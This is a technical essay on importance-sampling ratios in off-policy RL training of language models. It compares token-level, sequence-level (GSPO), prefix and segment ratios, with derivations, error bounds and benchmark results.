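Given the prefix, the suffix ratio is correlated with the shared reward, and this correlation is what turns $Q^\mu$ into $Q^\pi$. Removing the ratio reduces variance most at early tokens, where the suffix is longest, but the bias can also grow largest there. Avoiding both the variance and the bias would require an estimate of $A^\pi$ for each prefix, either from a value model that tracks the current policy or from fresh completions sampled from the current policy at that prefix. The value model introduces its own errors, and fresh completions require the extra generation that off-policy training was meant to avoid.

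With a shared outcome reward, the choice of ratio determines which policy each part of the response effectively comes from in the average update for a token:

| Ratio on the token's gradient | Text before the token | The token itself | Text after the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sequence | current policy | current policy | current policy |
| Prefix | current policy | current policy | behaviour policy |
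| Token-level | behaviour policy | current policy | behaviour policy |

Han and Hu treat the full-sequence ratio as giving an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward, and the token-level ratio as giving an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a surrogate objective. This surrogate matches the expected reward only to first order around the behaviour policy.

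## The objective that token-level ratios optimise

The surrogate that Han and Hu identify amounts to a thought experiment. Take a prefix that the behaviour policy wrote, let the current policy choose one token, and let the behaviour policy write the rest. Note how much this changes the expected reward, do the same at every position, and add up the changes:

$$L_\mu(\pi)=J(\mu)+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(y_{\le t})\big].$$

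Here $J(\mu)$ is the behaviour policy's expected reward, and $A^\mu(y_{\le t})$ is the advantage of token $y_t$ when the behaviour policy writes everything after it. The current policy never chooses two tokens in the same response. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, a paper on asynchronous training, prove that the gradient of this objective is exactly the token-level update:

$$\nabla_\theta L_\mu=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{H}\rho_t\,g_t\Big].$$

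This holds however much the two policies differ, as long as the behaviour policy gives nonzero probability to every token the current policy can choose. Token-level weighting is therefore exact, but for an objective other than the expected reward.

### Three mismatches

The essay *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* lists three differences between the surrogate and the expected reward:

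- *Action mismatch*: the behaviour policy chose the tokens. The token-level ratio corrects this.
- *State mismatch*: the behaviour policy also wrote the prefixes, and some of them may be much rarer or more common under the current policy. The token-level ratio leaves this alone.
- *Value mismatch*: the surrogate judges each token by how well the behaviour policy would have continued. These values are too low where the current policy has since improved and too high where it has got worse. The token-level ratio leaves this alone too.

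The last two disappear if one treats the whole response as a single action. The only state is then the prompt, which comes from a dataset, and the reward of a finished response does not depend on which policy would have continued it.

A two-token example isolates the state mismatch. The behaviour policy opens with A half the time and with B the other half, while the current policy opens with A 80 percent of the time. The token-level ratio weights the opening token correctly. At the second token, however, the update uses only the second token's own ratio, so the openings keep the shares they had in the training data:

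| Opening | Weight on second-token updates | Correct weight | Missing factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If separate parameters controlled the second token after A and after B, both would still move in the right direction, only at the wrong speeds. But a language model uses the same weights in every context. Suppose the second token is C or D, both policies pick each half the time, C is right after A, and D is right after B. Suppose also that one parameter raises the score of C after either opening. Its log-probability gradient is $+0.5$ for C and $-0.5$ for D, so the average contribution is $+0.25$ after A and $-0.25$ after B. The correct update is

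$$0.8\times0.25-0.2\times0.25=+0.15,$$

which makes C more likely, because the current policy usually opens with A. The token-level update is $0.5\times0.25-0.5\times0.25=0$. It balances the two openings as if the model still used them equally often.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gives a more extreme two-token example. After a certain first token, both policies always write the same second token, so that token's ratio is exactly 1. But the current policy may choose the first token far more often than the behaviour policy did, and the resulting divergence between prefixes has no upper limit. If the current policy chooses it with probability 0.5 and the behaviour policy did so with probability 0.001, the second token's ratio is still 1, and its weight is too small by a factor of 500.

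### The first-order derivation

In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, start from the full-sequence ratio and arrive at the same token-level update. They write each token-level ratio as $\rho_t=1+\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is small if the policies are close, and expand the product:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{H}(1+\delta_t)=1+\sum_t\delta_t+\sum_{i<j}\delta_i\delta_j+\cdots\approx1+\sum_t\delta_t.$$

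The expected reward is the average of $R$ times this product under the behaviour policy. After the approximation, the constant 1 has no gradient, and $\nabla_\theta\delta_t=\nabla_\theta\rho_t=\rho_t g_t$, so

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\sum_t\nabla_\theta\delta_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\sum_t\rho_t\,g_t\Big].$$

The factor of 1.6 is missing because the approximation drops the cross terms. For two tokens, the exact weight is $\rho_1\rho_2$, and its gradient is $\rho_2\nabla\rho_1+\rho_1\nabla\rho_2$. Dropping the cross term $\delta_1\delta_2$, where $\delta_t=\rho_t-1$, leaves only $\nabla\rho_1+\nabla\rho_2$. After opening A, $\rho_1=1.6$, so the second token's gradient is multiplied by 1 instead of 1.6. The first token's gradient also loses the factor $\rho_2$, which would have corrected the value mismatch.

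The cross terms are second-order in the objective but first-order in its gradient, because differentiating $\delta_i\delta_j$ leaves terms such as $\delta_i\nabla\delta_j$. To leading order, the token-level update therefore misses

$$\nabla_\theta J-\nabla_\theta L_\mu\approx\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\sum_t g_t\Big(\sum_{j<t}\delta_j+\sum_{j>t}\delta_j\Big)\Big].$$

The sum over earlier tokens is the state mismatch, and the sum over later tokens is the value mismatch. For each token, the token-level ratio keeps one correction, $\delta_t$, and drops $H-1$ others of the same order.

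Zheng and colleagues conclude that the importance weight is an inherent part of the first-order objective, but the expansion alone doesn't establish this. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expands the same product in logarithms, as $1+\sum_t\log\rho_t$. That is equally accurate to first order, but its gradient is $\sum_t g_t$, without any ratios. Both versions give the true gradient when the policies agree but miss first-order terms when they differ. A better reason for keeping the ratio is that it corrects the action mismatch exactly, which the unweighted update does not do.

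### When the dropped terms matter

Zheng and colleagues require both staleness and engine mismatch to be small. In a long response it is not enough for each $\delta_t$ to be small, since the approximation depends on how they add up. If every ratio were 1.001, the product and its approximation would be:

| Tokens | Product of ratios | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
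| 1,000 | 2.72 | 2 |
| 10,000 | about 21,900 | 11 |

Real deviations go in both directions and partly cancel, so the gap usually grows more slowly, but it can still become large. At a log-ratio of $-8.9$, as large as the gap in the reduced-precision runs of Li, Zhou and Lan, the logarithmic version of the approximation gives a weight of $-7.9$, although a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative.

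Yet in those runs, the bias that remained after their corrections was within the gradient noise. A large deviation distorts the average update only to the extent that it correlates with the rewards and gradients, and rounding differences don't necessarily do so. Small accumulated deviations therefore guarantee a good approximation, but the approximation can also be good when they are large.

*Selective Importance Sampling*, the method in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), is designed to reduce the approximation error by testing each sampled token. It treats tokens that pass as on-policy, with a ratio of 1, and keeps the usual ratio for the rest. The paper reports a proof of a tighter error bound. However, the method changes only the ratios, so the behaviour policy's prefixes stay in the data.

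Mixture-of-experts models can violate the conditions at a single token, because switching experts can make $\delta_t$ large. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with probability 0.9 in one engine and about 0.001 in the other.

Zheng and colleagues recommend *Routing Replay*, in which the training software reuses recorded expert choices. This brings the ratios closer to 1 but changes the objective again, because the update improves the model as it would behave with the recorded experts, while the deployed model will choose its own. One version records the choices that the training software makes with the old weights, which leaves the target policy unchanged for the first update on each batch. The other records the generating software's choices, which changes the target policy from the first update. The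 theory does not establish whether the better approximation is worth the added bias.

### Why the error bound grows with the square of length

Hu and colleagues bound the difference between the expected reward and the surrogate. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions after any prefix at position $t$. Total variation is the largest difference in probability that the policies assign to any set of tokens. Let $A_{\max}$ be the largest possible size of the advantage, and let $\bar\kappa$ be the average over positions of the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence at each. Then

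$$|J(\pi)-L_\mu(\pi)|\le4A_{\max}\sum_{t}\varepsilon_t\sum_{u<t}\varepsilon_u\le2A_{\max}\Big(\sum_t\varepsilon_t\Big)^2\le A_{\max}H^2\bar\kappa.$$

The proof starts from an identity that expresses $J(\pi)$ in the same form as the surrogate, but with prefixes from the current policy, so the surrogate's error comes entirely from the change of prefixes. The proof needs no separate term for the value mismatch, because a change in how the current policy continues a response also changes the later prefixes.

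At position $t$, switching from the behaviour policy to the current policy for one token changes the expected reward by at most $2A_{\max}\varepsilon_t$. This change depends on the prefix, and the two policies' prefix distributions differ by at most $\sum_{u<t}\varepsilon_u$. The second limit holds because the two policies can be sampled together so that they choose the same token as often as possible. The probability that they first differ at position $u$ is then at most $\varepsilon_u$, and summing over the positions before $t$ gives the limit. Multiplying the two limits together, with another factor of 2, gives the first bound.

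Each term in the bound pairs a token with an earlier token that may have changed its prefix. A response of $H$ tokens has $H(H-1)/2$ such pairs, so with a constant $\varepsilon$ the bound is $2A_{\max}H(H-1)\varepsilon^2$, which roughly quadruples when the response length doubles.

For 4,096 tokens and a maximum per-token divergence of 0.0001, Li, Liu and colleagues calculate that this kind of bound is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. They also derive tighter bounds, one of which grows with $H^{3/2}$ and gives 35. Their best bound is 4.1 when the total variation distance between the policies' distributions over whole responses is only 0.05 and the distance at each position is at most 0.005. At a distance of 0.05, the expected reward can change by at most 0.05, so an error bound about 80 times as large cannot certify a realistic improvement, even though they describe the guarantee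 as non-vacuous.

Bounds of this size say little about the actual error, because they add up the error from every pair as if all had the same sign. In fact $\delta_t$ averages to zero after every prefix under the behaviour policy, which causes extensive cancellation. The exact error is

$$J(\pi)-L_\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\sum_t\delta_t(\rho_{1:t-1}-1)\Big],$$

and the terms of the sum are uncorrelated with one another. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the chi-squared divergence is at most $d$ after every prefix, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

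$$|J(\pi)-L_\mu(\pi)|\le\tfrac12\sqrt{(1+d)^H-1-Hd}.$$

When two policies are close, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0001 usually corresponds to a chi-squared divergence of about 0.0002. The limit on the error is then 0.07 at 1,000 tokens and 0.34 at 4,096. It grows roughly in proportion to length at first and exponentially later. An error of 0.34 would be far larger than the gain from a typical update, so for long responses even this calculation does not guarantee that raising the surrogate raises the expected reward.

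Hu and colleagues also give a version of the bound that uses the average divergence over the behaviour policy's prefixes instead of the worst case. This version is easier to relate to data, but it uses the total variation distance instead of its square, which makes the bound larger when the policies are close.

### What a higher surrogate guarantees

Full-sequence ratios are thus unbiased for the expected reward $J$, and token-level ratios are unbiased for the surrogate $L_\mu$. Han and Hu describe the surrogate as a linear approximation of the expected reward in the space of policies. The expected reward is nonlinear in the token probabilities because it contains products of them, and the surrogate is its tangent at the behaviour policy. If the surrogate rises and the new policy stays close enough to the behaviour policy, the expected reward rises too.

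But the improvement is relative to the behaviour policy, and engine mismatch can make that policy worse than the model under training. Suppose the model solves 53 percent of problems in the training software but 50 percent in the faster, less precise generating software. An update that brings it to 51 percent satisfies the guarantee, even though the model was at 53 percent before. Han and Hu propose bringing the two engines closer together.

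Their unbiasedness result also requires unmodified ratios, which make the weighted gradients at each prefix average to zero. If developers cap the ratios, this average is generally no longer zero, and some tokens become more likely whenever the prefix tends to lead to an above-average reward, whether or not those tokens helped. Han and Hu show that subtracting the group mean does not remove this bias from the token-level estimator. *Score centering* removes it by subtracting the average weighted gradient at each prefix. But with a capped full-sequence ratio, score centering adds nothing once the group mean is subtracted.

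### Whether "biased" is a fair description

Token-level ratios generally give a biased estimate of the gradient of expected reward when the sampling and current policies differ. Larger batches reduce the variance of this estimate but not its bias. A capped full-sequence ratio is also biased, and without a cap, the variance of the product of token ratios is often prohibitive for long responses. The size of each estimator's error therefore matters more than whether it has one.

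Song and colleagues found variance to be the larger problem in an unusual off-policy setting. Their model revises an answer after reading written feedback, and training then makes the revised answer more likely when the feedback is absent. Training was more stable and final results were better without importance weights than with them, whether or not the weights were clipped. Since the experiments used token-level ratios, even a correction that avoids multiplying ratios across the whole answer may hurt training more than it helps.

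Li, Zhou and Lan measured the bias directly. They trained Qwen3 models on Countdown, a number puzzle, with responses of at most 377 tokens, and kept the generator's weights fixed for all 40 training steps. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the token-level update, with ratios capped at 2, differed from the on-policy update by no more than the noise between two on-policy updates. Token-level training still finished at 20.9 percent accuracy, compared with 46.5 percent for on-policy training and 0.2 percent with no correction. A bias too small to detect in one batch can accumulate over many, while independent noise tends to average out. This may explain the gap, but the experiment does not establish that it does.

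The 1.7-billion-parameter model fared much worse. At step 11, the effective sample size of its token-level ratios fell below half the batch, and the model began to diverge from on-policy training. Its accuracy fell from 33.4 percent before training to 0.5 percent at the end. The essay describes token-level objectives as surrogates that "degrade gracefully" as the policies drift apart, which fits the smaller model better than the larger one. Li, Zhou and Lan attribute the failure to the capped tokens, so this result does not isolate the effects of the state and value mismatches.

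In another experiment on the larger model, which bears more directly on state mismatch, they clipped the ratios and applied score centering but again left the generator's weights unchanged. Two of three runs fell below their starting accuracy and produced answers of about 26 tokens. On the generator's prefixes, the models still looked close to on-policy training. On the models' own responses, about 90 percent of the divergence from the initial model came from tokens to which that model gave a probability below 0.001. The generator almost never produced those tokens, so the training data contained almost none of the prefixes on which the models had gone wrong. When Li, Zhou and Lan copied the current weights to the generator each time the effective sample size fell below half, all three runs stayed above their starting accuracy. These runs averaged 51.9 percent, compared with 57.6 percent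 for on-policy training.

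## The sequence-level ratio and its length-normalised form

Token-level ratios correct only part of the mismatch between the two policies. The full-sequence ratio corrects all of it, but varies too much on long responses. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), published by Alibaba's Qwen team in July 2025, reduces this variation by taking the nth root of the full-sequence ratio, where n is the number of tokens in the response. The team used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models, and other developers still build on it. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, uses GSPO as its base objective.

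### Definition and gradient

Zheng and colleagues define the ratio for response $i$ as

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}=\exp\Big(\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log\rho_{i,t}\Big),$$

which is the geometric mean of the response's token-level ratios. The objective is

$$J_{\mathrm{GSPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\Big],$$

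with the same shared advantage $A_i$ as in GRPO. The clip function now acts on the whole response, so a response that falls on the wrong side of the range contributes nothing to the update.

Zheng and colleagues argue that without the root, changes in the likelihood of a few tokens could make the ratio fluctuate dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different clip ranges. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), which takes the same root in a related objective, plots the unnormalised ratios of rewarded responses during a GRPO run and shows that they could become very large, especially on longer responses.

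Suppose the chi-squared divergence is 0.001 per token, the log-ratios are uncorrelated, and each response has 10,000 tokens. By a rough calculation, about 95 percent of the full-sequence ratios then lie between 0.00001 and 4. Length normalisation takes the 10,000th root of each ratio, which narrows this range to between 0.9989 and 1.0001.

*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) points out that $s_i$ is also a ratio of perplexities. A model's perplexity on a text is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the tokens, so a more predictable text has a lower perplexity. If training lowers the perplexity of a response from 2.00 to 1.99, then $s_i=2.00/1.99\approx1.005$.

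To get the gradient, note that $\nabla s_i=s_i\nabla\log s_i$ and that $\log s_i$ is an average over tokens. Write $g_{i,t}$ for the log-probability gradient of token $t$. Before clipping, response $i$ contributes

$$\text{GSPO: } A_i\,\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_t s_i\,g_{i,t},\qquad\text{GRPO: } A_i\,\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_t \rho_{i,t}\,g_{i,t}.$$

GSPO and GRPO both divide the sum of token gradients by the response length, GSPO because it takes the length-th root of the sequence ratio and GRPO because it explicitly averages over tokens. Within that sum, GRPO weights each token's gradient by that token's own ratio, while GSPO uses the length-normalised sequence ratio for every token in the response.

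Switching from token-level ratios to the length-normalised sequence ratio takes about one line of code. In the pseudo-code on the fine-tuning library Swift's documentation page, *Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO)*, GRPO exponentiates each token's log-ratio, while GSPO first averages the log-ratios over the response.

### One response under four schemes

Take a response of four tokens with token-level ratios 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.85. Their product is 1.1475, and its fourth root is about 1.035. The prefix ratios are the running products. Before clipping, and leaving aside the common division by length, the tokens' gradients have these weights:

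| Ratio | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Full-sequence | 1.1475 | 1.1475 | 1.1475 | 1.1475 |
| Length-normalised | 1.035 | 1.035 | 1.035 | 1.035 |
| Prefix | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.1475 |

The last token is less likely under the current policy than under the behaviour policy, so the token-level ratio reduces its weight. The other three schemes increase its weight because the response as a whole has become more likely.

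GRPO and GSPO give the response almost the same total weight. The token-level ratios have an arithmetic mean of 1.0625, while GSPO uses their geometric mean, 1.035. The gap between the two means shrinks as the ratios approach each other. The methods differ mainly in how they divide the weight among the tokens.

Real ratios lie much closer to 1 than those in the example. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), another paper from the Qwen team, reports that they were sharply concentrated around 1 across more than 100,000 off-policy responses containing over a billion tokens. The variance of the log-ratios within a response was typically below 0.02, compared with 0.049 in the example. It tended to be larger in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B than in Qwen3-4B, which uses all its weights for every token.

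Moving each ratio in the example nine-tenths of the way to 1 gives 1.05, 0.99, 1.0 and 0.985. The product is then 1.024 and the geometric mean 1.006, so the choice of scheme would hardly matter for a response this short. If these four ratios repeated 1,000 times, the product would be about 18 billion, while the geometric mean would still be 1.006. In actual responses, deviations above and below 1 cancel far more than they do in this example.

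### GSPO-token

In some tasks, different parts of a response deserve different advantages. An agent might make a useful search in one turn and misread the result in the next. For such cases Zheng and colleagues offer a variant, GSPO-token, which replaces $s_i$ with

$$s_{i,t}=\operatorname{sg}[s_i]\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\operatorname{sg}[\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})]}.$$

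The *stop-gradient* operator $\operatorname{sg}$ tells the software to use a quantity's value but treat it as a constant when differentiating. The fraction always equals 1, so $s_{i,t}$ has the same value as $s_i$. Its gradient, though, is $s_i\,g_{i,t}$, which involves only token $t$. Averaged over the response, the unclipped update becomes

$$\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_t s_i\,A_{i,t}\,g_{i,t},$$

where each token has its own advantage $A_{i,t}$.

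This construction is necessary because putting token advantages directly into GSPO's objective would average them. Suppose a response has two equally long turns, with an advantage of $+1$ for the first and $-1$ for the second. The average is zero, so the model would learn nothing from the response. GSPO-token instead makes the first turn more likely and the second less likely. If all tokens share one advantage, GSPO-token is identical to GSPO.

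Clipping also depends on the sign of the advantage. When $s_i$ is above the clipping range, only the response's tokens with negative advantages contribute to the update.

### Matching the unit of reward

Zheng and colleagues base GSPO on the principle that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". A grader scores the whole response, so they conclude that the off-policy correction should apply to the whole response too.

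The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts treating the completed response as a single action with treating each token as an action. The principle fits the first framing, but the second is also valid because both lead to the same gradient on fresh data.

The choice between token-level and sequence-level ratios starts to matter when the policies differ, and how much it matters depends on the size of the difference. Five months after GSPO, Zheng and colleagues, many of whom had also worked on GSPO, defended the token-level objective in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* as a first-order approximation to the expected reward. The paper uses token-level ratios and clips individual tokens, which they found had "worked decently", and leaves the clipping of whole responses for future work. Even many of GSPO's developers therefore treat the token-level objective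 as a valid local surrogate, provided the policies stay close.

Li and Liu (2025) set a similar limit. They consider the bias of token-level ratios tolerable when it comes only from policy updates, which clipping can control, but intolerable when differences between engines or in expert routing also contribute. Their argument relies on a bound on this bias that grows with the square of the response length and may far exceed the actual bias.

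Another difficulty is that the principle doesn't lead to GSPO. If the response is a single action, importance sampling calls for the full-sequence ratio, without the root that GSPO takes. GSPO-token departs further from the principle when each turn has its own advantage, because the unit of reward is then the turn, but the ratio still covers the entire response.

### One sample from each next-token distribution

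Importance sampling requires averaging over many samples, but GRPO's data usually contain only one token drawn after any given prefix. Zheng and colleagues' second objection to GRPO is that its ratio therefore cannot correct the next-token distribution and only adds noise.

This confuses a single estimate with the average of many. Drawing more tokens after the same prefix would reduce the estimate's variance without changing its mean, but averaging over the batch can also reduce the variance. A batch of 1,024 long responses contains millions of tokens after different prefixes, and they all contribute to one gradient because the model uses the same weights for every prefix. As the previous section showed, the expected value of that gradient is exactly the gradient of the surrogate objective.

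The objection that one draw per distribution makes a ratio useless would also count against sequence-level ratios. Li and Liu (2025) prove that the full-sequence ratio is unbiased by summing over every possible response. The same proof works for a token, with the sum taken over the vocabulary. In practice, GSPO samples perhaps 16 responses to a prompt, out of an astronomically large number, and almost never samples the same long response twice.

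The remaining concern is variance. Only one token is sampled at each prefix, so an extreme ratio there can't be averaged with other samples from the same prefix, and its noise can only cancel against noise from elsewhere in the batch. Whether this matters depends on how extreme the ratios are.

### Do unequal weights accumulate as noise?

With clipping, a token's weight in GRPO can be anywhere from 0 to $1+\varepsilon$ if the advantage is positive, and anything from $1-\varepsilon$ up, without limit, if it is negative. Zheng and colleagues argue that the effects of these unequal weights accumulate during training and become unpredictable, a source of instability that equal weights remove.

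The extra noise looks small for typical tokens. If the size of a token's gradient were unrelated to its ratio, a ratio variance of 0.02 would add about 2 percent to the mean square of the weighted gradient. The shared advantage is probably a much larger source of noise.

GSPO is much less sensitive than GRPO to outlier token ratios. Suppose a token in a failed response of 4,000 tokens has a ratio of 50. GRPO multiplies that token's gradient by 50, and clipping does not limit this because the advantage is negative and the ratio is high. In GSPO, the same token raises the weight of the whole response by a factor of only $50^{1/4000}\approx1.001$. The argument for GSPO is therefore strongest for mixture-of-experts models, where a change in the selected experts can produce such ratios.

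But the unequal weights are also useful. In the first section's example, the behaviour policy picks A over B with probability 0.8, and the current policy does so with probability 0.6. If the choice makes no difference to the reward, and every response that reaches this point has an advantage of $+1$, the update should leave the probabilities of A and B unchanged.

Let the adjustable parameter be the score the model gives to A. The log-probability gradient is $+0.4$ when the sampled token is A and $-0.6$ when it is B. The token-level ratios are 0.75 and 2, and the weighted average is

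$$0.8\times0.75\times0.4-0.2\times2\times0.6=0.$$

With equal weights it is

$$0.8\times0.4-0.2\times0.6=+0.20,$$

so the update makes A more likely merely because the behaviour policy chose it more often. With an advantage of $-1$, A would become less likely for an equally poor reason. This is the same kind of bias that Han and Hu found when developers cap token-level ratios.

GSPO's weights $s_i$ differ slightly between responses containing A and responses containing B. If each response has 1,000 tokens and the ratios at the other positions are 1, the weights are $0.75^{1/1000}\approx0.9997$ and $2^{1/1000}\approx1.0007$. The average update is still $+0.1998$, so GSPO removes about a thousandth of the error that the token-level ratio removes entirely.

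In the third part of the argument, weighting tokens equally protects the update from extreme token ratios but gives up the one correction that token-level ratios make exactly.

### What the geometric mean corrects

An importance weight must convert averages under the behaviour policy into averages under the current one. As the example shows, the geometric mean does not do this in general. Zhang and colleagues therefore classify GSPO's ratio as biased, like the token-level ratio. *Rethinking GSPO* also identifies the unnormalised ratio as the theoretically correct one.

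*VESPO* makes the bias more specific. Any positive weight on whole responses shifts the average towards some distribution, and one can work out which. For responses of a fixed length $T$, GSPO's weight gives

$$Q(y\mid x)\propto\mu(y\mid x)^{1-1/T}\,\pi(y\mid x)^{1/T}.$$

$Q$ is a geometric blend of the current policy and the behaviour policy. At $T=1$ it is the current policy. At $T=1{,}000$ the exponent on the current policy is 0.001, so $Q$ is almost indistinguishable from the behaviour policy. A 1,000-token response that is 100 times as likely under the current policy as under the behaviour policy gets a weight of 1.0046.

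The strength of the correction also depends on length. *ReSPO* (2026) notes that GSPO gives two responses with the same average log-ratio the same weight, even if their lengths differ. If the average is 0.001, a 100-token response and a 10,000-token response both get a weight of 1.001, although the correct weights are 1.1 and about 22,000.

On long responses, GSPO is close to a policy gradient without importance weights, plus a rule that discards responses whose ratios are too far from 1. Like GRPO, it does not correct for the prefixes and continuations coming from the behaviour policy. GRPO does correct the action mismatch, but GSPO leaves most of it. The case for GSPO therefore rests on stability, because its weights have very little variance, and the uncorrected bias may be small if clipping and frequent resampling keep the policies close.

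Another claimed benefit also depends on this averaging. Zheng and colleagues expect sequence likelihoods to tolerate engine mismatch better than token likelihoods do, which would let developers use the probabilities logged by the generating software instead of recomputing them. They offer this as an intuition and don't measure it. Averaging cancels rounding errors in opposite directions, but not a consistent error. Li, Zhou and Lan's reduced-precision runs had a mismatch of about 0.02 nats per token. If all of that mismatch were in the same direction, $s_i$ would be about 0.98 or 1.02 before any update, which is at least 50 times as far from 1 as the clip range in GSPO's own experiment allowed.

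### The original benchmark comparison

For that experiment, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on example responses and then trained it with GSPO or GRPO. They split each batch of responses into four mini-batches and made one update on each, so all but the first used slightly stale data. They tracked the training reward and three benchmarks:

- AIME'24, a mathematics competition, with accuracy averaged over 32 samples per problem
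- LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, using problems from October 2024 to February 2025 and averaging over 8 samples
- CodeForces, a competitive programming site, with an Elo rating like those in chess

The settings differed in other ways besides the ratio:

| Setting | GSPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ratio | one per response, length-normalised | one per token |
| Unit of clipping | whole response | single token |
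| Clip range below and above 1 | 0.0003 and 0.0004 | 0.2 and 0.27 |
| Routing Replay | no | yes |

The clip ranges differ by a factor of more than 600 because averaging over a response brings the ratio so close to 1. Equal ranges would have been meaningless, and Zheng and colleagues say they tuned GRPO's range carefully to make the comparison fair. They gave GRPO Routing Replay, which reuses recorded expert choices, because GRPO did not converge properly on this model without it.

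GSPO trained stably throughout. With the same compute and number of prompts, it reached higher training accuracy and better benchmark results than GRPO, even though the fraction of tokens it clipped was about a hundred times larger. Zheng and colleagues take this as further evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy.

The experiment is good evidence that the complete GSPO recipe works better on this model than the complete GRPO recipe, and that GSPO doesn't need Routing Replay, but it doesn't show which difference between the recipes was responsible. GSPO might have won because it gave tokens equal weights, because it discarded whole responses, or because its much tighter range kept only the responses closest to the behaviour policy. GRPO also needed Routing Replay, which Zheng and colleagues warn can limit the model's capacity, so Routing Replay may have reduced GRPO's performance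 even while keeping it stable. To isolate the effect of the ratio, one would have to keep the clipping decisions fixed and change only the weights of the unclipped tokens.

Later comparisons by other groups also favour GSPO, mostly by modest margins. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, in percent, was:

| Source | Model | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VESPO* | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.8 | 26.7 |
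| *VESPO* | Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.6 | 56.4 |
| *VESPO* | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 57.0 | 59.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 43.2 | 47.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 54.6 | 55.5 |

The *VESPO* runs made eight updates per batch and used each method's official settings. Zhang and colleagues let the models write and run Python code, and kept the training settings the same except for the ratio design. On their 14-billion-parameter model, GSPO scored lower on one of the four benchmarks, with 46.0 percent against 51.5. In both papers, switching from GRPO to GSPO still changed both the weights and the unit of clipping, so these comparisons cannot separate the two effects. GSPO's advantage may come largely from which responses it clips, since its weights are rarely far from 1.

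## Ratios over prefixes, segments and turns

Several methods published since GSPO use ratios that cover more than one token but less than a whole response. They differ in how they group tokens and in whether they multiply the token-level ratios in a group or take their geometric mean. The choice between product and geometric mean matters at least as much as the grouping. The product is the correct weight for a passage given the text before it, whereas the geometric mean leaves most of the mismatch uncorrected, as it does in GSPO. In methods that use the geometric mean, the grouping therefore mainly determines which tokens clipping removes together.

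### Prefix ratios with widening limits

CTPO (Cumulative Token Policy Optimization), which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, weights each token by its prefix ratio. The weight of token 501 is the weight of token 500 times one more ratio, so neighbouring tokens have nearly the same weight. If an early token has become half as likely, the weight of every later token halves too. The earlier proof supports this weighting only if a token's advantage doesn't depend on anything after that token. CTPO's shared advantage doesn't meet this condition.

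Clipping prefix ratios is awkward because the spread of their logarithms grows roughly with $\sqrt t$ along the response. With a fixed range of 0.5 to 5, clipping affected almost no early tokens but up to 20 percent of late ones. CTPO instead widens the range at the same rate as the spread:

$$e^{-0.025\sqrt t}\le\rho_{1:t}\le e^{0.05\sqrt t}.$$

| Position | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
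| 1 | 0.975 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 1.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 4.9 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 87 |

This kept the clipped share at roughly 5 to 10 percent at all positions, but the weights can still be large, as the upper limit at position 8,000 shows.

The $\sqrt t$ rule also doesn't account for a slower downward drift in the prefix ratio. Token log-ratios average slightly below zero under the behaviour policy, so the logarithm of the prefix ratio falls on average in proportion to $t$. At a divergence of 0.001 per token, the typical prefix ratio would drop below CTPO's lower limit after about 2,500 tokens. The steady clipping rates suggest that the divergence was smaller in these experiments, but the rule may fit less well with staler data or longer responses.

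Zhang and colleagues tested CTPO against GRPO and GSPO in the Python-assisted mathematics runs from the previous section, which allowed up to five rounds of code and 8,000 tokens per response. On Qwen3-4B, CTPO led on all four benchmarks and averaged 51.4 percent, 3.7 points above GSPO and 8.2 above GRPO. The results for Qwen3-14B were less uniform:

| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
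|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.3 | 49.8 | 61.9 | 51.5 | 54.6 |
| GSPO | 56.4 | 56.1 | 63.3 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| CTPO, fixed limits | 55.5 | 57.5 | 62.6 | 47.1 | 55.7 |
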